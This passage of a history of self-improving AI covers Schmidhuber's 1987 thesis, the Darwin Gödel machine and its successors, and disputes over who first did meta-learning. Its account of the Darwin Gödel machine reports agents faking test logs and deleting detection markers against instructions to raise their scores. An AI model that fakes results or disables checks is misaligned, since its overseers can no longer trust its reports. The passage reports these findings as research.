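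Zhang and colleagues also ran the comparison missing from the key-and-door experiment. They had the original agent write all the modifications, however good its descendants became. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off, which suggests that the evolved agents were better at improving agents, not only at fixing other people's software. A version without the archive also did worse, because one bad change could hold back all the later ones.

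The machine rewrote the tools and procedures around the language model, but much of the system stayed fixed, including the model's weights, the benchmarks, and the rules for keeping and selecting agents.

Sakana AI reports that an agent faked a log of software tests it had never run, then took the log as evidence that its changes worked. The researchers tried to use the Darwin Gödel machine to fix this problem. They added markers to genuine tool use so that a checker could detect fakes, and scored agents on how well they avoided faking. One agent earned the perfect score of 2.0 by removing the markers, against explicit instructions. Another, which had partly solved the problem, scored 1.67, so selection by score would have favoured the agent that cheated. Cheating was more frequent when the agents could see the checker's code. As with the stolen money in PSALM3, the agent obtained the reward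 without doing the intended work.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent's test score may also be a poor guide to how much its descendants will improve. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, examined this problem in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026). In the Darwin Gödel machine's search on 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation between an agent's own score and the best score among its descendants was only 0.29.

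The Huxley-Gödel machine instead pools the results of an agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade. In an invented example, agent A passes six tests out of ten, but its two descendants pass only four each. Agent B passes four, and its two descendants pass seven each. A has the higher score, but its clade has passed 14 tests out of 30 and B's has passed 18, so the machine is more likely to build on B. With the pooled scores, the correlation rose to 0.78. The success-story algorithm similarly evaluates a change by everything that follows it.

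Starting from 40 per cent on the 60 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel machine reached 56.7 per cent and the Darwin Gödel machine 53.3 per cent. The difference is two tasks and could easily be luck. The saving in computation is more impressive. The Huxley-Gödel machine used 517 processor-hours against the Darwin Gödel machine's 1,231, and 347 against 2,385 on Polyglot, though part of this saving comes from running many tests and modifications in parallel. A longer run on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the evolved agent solved 40.1 per cent, its ancestor 34.8 per cent, and a leading human-designed agent running on the same model 39.6 per cent.

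Wang and colleagues prove that a machine that knew exactly how well each clade would eventually do could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. But they assume that trials are repeatable, that finding proofs uses no resources and that only the final agent's score matters. The original Gödel machine has none of these advantages, so the theorem connects the new method to a much easier version of Schmidhuber's problem.

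### An editable improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel machine has another fixed part, a handwritten procedure that turns an agent's test results into instructions for its next change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made this part editable. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies the whole program, including itself. The researchers reject using a separate agent to modify the meta agent because it would only move the problem up a level. Schmidhuber had collapsed the levels of his PSALMs into one for much the same reason.

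Hyperagents gained about as much on Polyglot as the Darwin Gödel machine had. They also improved at tasks that require very different skills from rewriting code. Their median score over five runs at predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from 0 to 0.71, while a version with a fixed meta agent stayed at 0. The zeros exaggerate the contrast, because the initial agent failed only by giving its answers in the wrong format. A Darwin Gödel machine that people had adapted to the task scored 0.59, which was not statistically significantly different from the hyperagents' score.

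A further experiment tested learning to learn more directly. The researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and on designing rewards for a simulated robot, and gave them a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They froze the meta agents and let each one produce 50 rounds of new task agents:

| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain in grading score |
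|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the part that makes improvements. Among other things, the evolved meta agents had begun keeping records of which changes had worked and notes on what to try next. This result is the clearest evidence in any of these experiments for the thesis's central idea, because a procedure for improving agents had itself improved, and the improvement carried over to a different task.

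However, earlier experience may have given the hyperagents only a head start. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.61 and those with earlier experience reached 0.64, which again was not a significant difference. The researchers do not claim that improvement accelerated. The language model, the tasks, the scoring and (in the main experiments) the rule for selecting parents stayed fixed.

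*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes another successor, the Red Queen Gödel machine, which evolves a reviewer alongside the coding agent, so part of the feedback changes too. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists scores of 78.3 per cent on the 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.3 per cent on Polyglot for a further successor, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026). That system uses a newer language model, so the scores alone cannot show how much of the gain comes from a better way of improving agents.

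All these systems can adopt a useless change because it passed a test by luck. If 80 changes make no real difference and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by accident, about four will pass. *SGM* (2025), short for Statistical Gödel Machine, limits the total risk of such errors across all its decisions. It might allow a 2.5 per cent risk on the first decision, 1.25 per cent on the second and so on, which keeps the chance of ever adopting a useless change below 5 per cent. The guarantee covers only the chosen measure of success, so it would not stop an agent from deleting markers to raise its score.

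### Automated research at AI companies

AI companies also use AI agents to do part of their research. This work may speed up the development of better models, which could then do more of the research. But people supervise the work, and the company decides what to study and which results to use in the next model. A self-referential learner, by contrast, makes and installs changes to itself, including changes to the procedure that will produce the next ones.

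## The claims to have been first

Schmidhuber has described his 1987 work as a first in meta-learning, genetic programming and recursive self-improvement. In each case someone else had already done something similar, so whether the claim is true depends on its exact wording.

### Meta-learning

The title of Schmidhuber's 2020 summary, "Metalearning or Learning to Learn Since 1987", suggests that the subject began with him. In the text he is more careful and calls the thesis "my first publication" on it. The thesis can be the first by anyone only under his narrow definition, which requires a learning algorithm that is written in a universal language and can rewrite its own code.

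This leaves out programs that only tune a few settings, such as the mutation rates in the evolution strategies of Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel. In slides from January 2017, Schmidhuber also excludes transfer learning. A neural network trained on one set of images often learns a second set faster because it starts with better weights, but the algorithm that adjusts those weights stays the same.

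Many researchers use a broader definition. Sebastian Thrun and Lorien Pratt proposed in 1998 that a system learns to learn if its performance on each task improves both with experience of that task and with the number of tasks it has encountered. This definition includes transfer learning and does not require the learner to be a machine.

The American psychologist Harry Harlow studied learning to learn in this broad sense in 1949, and used the phrase "learning how to learn". He gave monkeys hundreds of problems, each with a new pair of objects, one of which always hid food. On the first trial a monkey could only guess, but the result showed which object to choose on the second. At first the monkeys needed many trials to settle on the right object. After a few hundred problems, they nearly always chose it on the second trial.

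R. M. Friedberg described the corresponding problem for machines in 1958, after experiments in which a computer wrote short programs by making random changes. He wrote that such a machine might discover how to do a task, but "it would still have to be told precisely how to learn". This is roughly what Schmidhuber wanted to change. Banzhaf, Nordin and colleagues (1998), in *Genetic Programming*, quote the passage as an early statement of the central issue in machine learning.

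Several researchers had made partial attempts by 1987. In 1976 John Rice posed the algorithm selection problem, which is to predict from a problem's features which of several algorithms will probably do best on it. A program can learn to do this from past results, but it can choose only among algorithms that people have written. Pappa, Ochoa and colleagues (2013), in *Contrasting meta-learning and hyper-heuristic research*, trace meta-learning back through Rice. In their account, the field took shape in the late 1980s and formally began in 1992 with MLT, a project whose program recommended algorithms to users.

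Paul Utgoff studied a learner's bias, the assumptions that lead it to choose some explanations of its data over others. His program, described in 1986, learned concepts from examples and expressed them in a restricted language. If no description in that language fitted the examples, the program added new terms, which widened the range of concepts it could learn afterwards.

In the same year, John Grefenstette used one genetic algorithm to tune six settings of another, including the population size, the rates of mutation and recombination, and the method of selection. If each setting had eight possible values, the outer algorithm could choose among 262,144 versions of the same genetic algorithm. Meta-evolution has no such limit because its operators are programs. Pappa and colleagues report the criticism that in work like Grefenstette's, the outer algorithm also has settings that someone must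 choose. This criticism applies equally to the thesis.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published soon after the thesis, in 1990 and 1991. They wrote the rule by which a neural network changes its connections as a formula with adjustable parameters, then looked for parameters that made the network learn well. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) credits them with learning simple rules that avoid backpropagation.

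Which of these counts as the start of meta-learning depends on the definition:

| What counts as meta-learning | Early example |
|---|---|
| Learning new tasks faster after practice on similar ones | Harlow's monkeys, 1949 |
| A program that adjusts the settings of a learning algorithm | Evolution strategies, 1960s |
| A program that discovers new methods of learning | EURISKO, reported in 1983 |
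| A learning algorithm in a universal language that can rewrite itself | Schmidhuber's thesis, 1987 |

The abstract of Schmidhuber's thesis already requires a system to be able to manipulate all its relevant parts, so he did not invent the narrow definition afterwards to secure his priority. But the thesis only partly meets his full 2020 definition, which also requires a framework around the self-modifying code that lets only useful changes survive. His examples are the success-story algorithm and the Gödel machine, not the thesis, whose last prototype let agents profit from theft.

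Schmidhuber also applies the definition inconsistently. In the same summary he writes that meta-learning "became hot in the 2010s", and he includes his group's MetaGenRL, a system that learns new learning algorithms but does not rewrite the procedure it uses to find them. If MetaGenRL counts, EURISKO is a serious rival, since it came four years before the thesis. The thesis has a good claim to be first if only self-rewriting learners count, but that field is much smaller than the one that became popular.

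### Programs of unlimited size

In 2020 Schmidhuber described the 1987 report by Dickmanns and colleagues, which he co-wrote, as "what I think was the first paper on Genetic Programming" for programs of unlimited size in a universal language. Both qualifications matter, because other researchers had evolved programs earlier. Friedberg's experiments used random changes much like mutation, but every program was exactly 64 instructions long. In 1983 Stephen Smith described evolving rule sets of varying length.

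Cramer (1985) is the closest predecessor. Nichael Cramer evolved small programs for multiplying two numbers, and good ones appeared 72 per cent more often than in a control sample. In his first language, a program was a list of statements that could call one another, which caused trouble when he recombined two programs. He then represented programs as trees so that he could exchange whole branches between them. Koza later used trees too.

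Cramer's trees could grow and shrink, and he restrained their size by giving large programs lower scores. This penalty is not a fixed limit, so "unlimited size" does little to distinguish the Munich report from his work. The difference is that Cramer's language was not fully Turing equivalent, meaning that it could not express every possible computation, whereas the Munich report's Prolog can.

The other rival is John Koza, the American computer scientist who established genetic programming as a field. In a foreword to the book by Banzhaf and colleagues, he dates his first run to October 1987, when he solved a pair of linear equations and found a program for the Fibonacci numbers. He recalls having the idea that year on a flight home from a conference in Italy.

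The Munich report is dated only 1987, but Schmidhuber says his thesis, dated 14 May, already applied the technique to itself. If so, he and his colleagues had the idea more than four months before Koza's first run.

Koza presented his method in *Hierarchical Genetic Algorithms Operating on Populations of Computer Programs* in 1989, with experiments in five areas of AI. The Munich report came out two years earlier, if a report for an advanced laboratory course counts as a publication. Cramer's conference paper is two years older than the Munich report, so Schmidhuber's claim to have been first holds only if it includes the words "universal language".

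### "First concrete RSI"

Schmidhuber claimed much more for the thesis in later slides than he had in 1987. In the 2017 slides, he calls it the "first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI". He leaves the word "first" out of that caption in a 2016 version of the talk, but the reference lists in both versions describe the thesis as "First concrete RSI" (recursive self-improvement). In another, undated set of slides, he adds that he was "trying to make a first step towards superintelligence".

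The word "concrete" distinguishes the thesis from a 1965 argument by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Schmidhuber describes Good's argument as "informal remarks", which is fair as far as self-improvement goes. Good argued that a sufficiently capable machine could improve on its own design, but he gave no procedure for doing so. Schmidhuber's thesis specified what the programs would change, how they would earn credit and how the next level would work, so a programmer could start from it.

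EURISKO is harder to dismiss as a predecessor because it was a working program. Schmidhuber objected that such programs could not change essential parts of their own behaviour, but this objection also applies to meta-evolution, whose top-level operator is fixed. That leaves the PSALMs, whose agents could modify one another, as the basis for the claim to have been first.

Schmidhuber implemented PSALMs, but by his own account the results were not suited to showing concrete cases of self-reference. The thesis therefore gave a concrete specification and a partly concrete running program, but it did not demonstrate recursive self-improvement (RSI). It can defensibly be called the "first concrete design" if a design must let the system change its own essential parts, but not the "first concrete RSI", because RSI is a process and there is no evidence that it took place in the 1987 trials.

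### Influence on later work

Banzhaf and colleagues write that several researchers evolved programs before Koza's 1992 book, but that their work went largely unrecognised because it was buried in the much larger literature on genetic algorithms. The Munich report was especially easy to miss because it was a German laboratory report and its title, which translates as "The genetic algorithm: an implementation in Prolog", does not mention evolving programs.

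Koza's team, by contrast, published solutions to 81 different problems, and Koza made the case for the method in a book of more than 800 pages. He had studied at the University of Michigan, where he learned about genetic algorithms from John Holland's work, so he did not need the Munich report to arrive at the idea. Langdon's short prehistory of the field in *Jaws 30* (2023) includes Alan Turing's 1948 paper on machine intelligence, early experiments at Columbia and Manchester, and the German evolution strategies. It does not mention the Munich report, although Langdon compiles the bibliography that lists it.

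Meta-evolution seems to have had a similar history. Pappa and colleagues credit Mihai Oltean, working in the 2000s, with first using an evolutionary algorithm to generate a complete evolutionary algorithm. Schmidhuber had proposed something very close to this in 1987, but Oltean carried it out.

Researchers on neural networks have given the thesis more credit. Andrychowicz and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, cite it in their 2016 paper on learned optimizers. The usual way to train a network is to repeat a hand-written update:

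θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α∇f(θₜ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, f measures its error, ∇f is the gradient, which gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced the hand-written step with the output of a second, small network g, which has weights φ of its own:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + gₜ(∇f(θₜ), φ)

In "Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent" (2016), one network learned a rule for updating the weights of another. It was trained to keep the other network's error low throughout that network's training. The learned rule beat four standard optimizers at training a small network to recognise handwritten digits. It still did so when the number of hidden units was doubled from 20 to 40, but it failed when the units' activation function was changed. An ordinary hand-written optimizer trained the network that learned the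 rule, so the system had one meta-level with a fixed procedure above it.

The paper led to a dispute over credit. In the 2016 NIPS reviews, an anonymous reviewer objected mainly to the paper's account of earlier work. The reviewer wrote that the thesis was, to their knowledge, the first work on learning general learning algorithms in a universal programming language. The reviewer also complained, as Schmidhuber has, that Thrun and Pratt had confused meta-learning with transfer learning.

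The most specific complaint concerned Hochreiter's 2001 network. In the submitted version, Andrychowicz and colleagues wrote that earlier systems did not directly address whether a learned training procedure would work on new problems. The reviewer replied that Hochreiter had trained his network on some quadratic functions and then given it new ones, which it learned 30 times faster than backpropagation.

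Andrychowicz and colleagues dropped the sentence from the published version, and they were right to if the reviewer's account of the experiment is correct. They now say their method builds on the 2001 work of Hochreiter and of Younger and colleagues. They also call Schmidhuber's self-modifying networks of 1992 and 1993 "perhaps the most general approach to meta-learning" and say these built on the thesis. But they add that this generality makes the learning rules very difficult to train. They still cite Thrun and Pratt for the idea's long history.

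The thesis is therefore a distant ancestor of learned optimizers. In his neural networks of the early 1990s, Schmidhuber kept the thesis's aim of self-reference but replaced its methods, evolution and markets, with gradient descent. Andrychowicz and colleagues later dropped self-reference too, since their optimizer does not rewrite itself.

They also describe a line of work that starts with Bengio's learned rules and continues with Runarsson and Jonsson, who replaced Bengio's simple formula with a neural network in 2000. Nothing in their account connects this work to the thesis, and learned optimizers would probably have appeared without it.

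The thesis most clearly influenced Schmidhuber's own later work. He developed the success-story algorithm after criticising how the thesis assigned credit, and he compared the Gödel machine with both of the thesis's designs. The recent coding agents that rewrite themselves are named after the Gödel machine, so the thesis influenced them at least indirectly, although their methods depend much more on language models.

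Much of this history comes from Schmidhuber himself, and some people object that a participant should not write it. In *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022), he replies that he seems to know the subject better than others and considers it his duty to document it, even at the risk of an apparent conflict of interest. He expects future historians to correct any bias. For meta-learning, any bias is more likely to be in the choice of definition than in the dates, which anyone can check.
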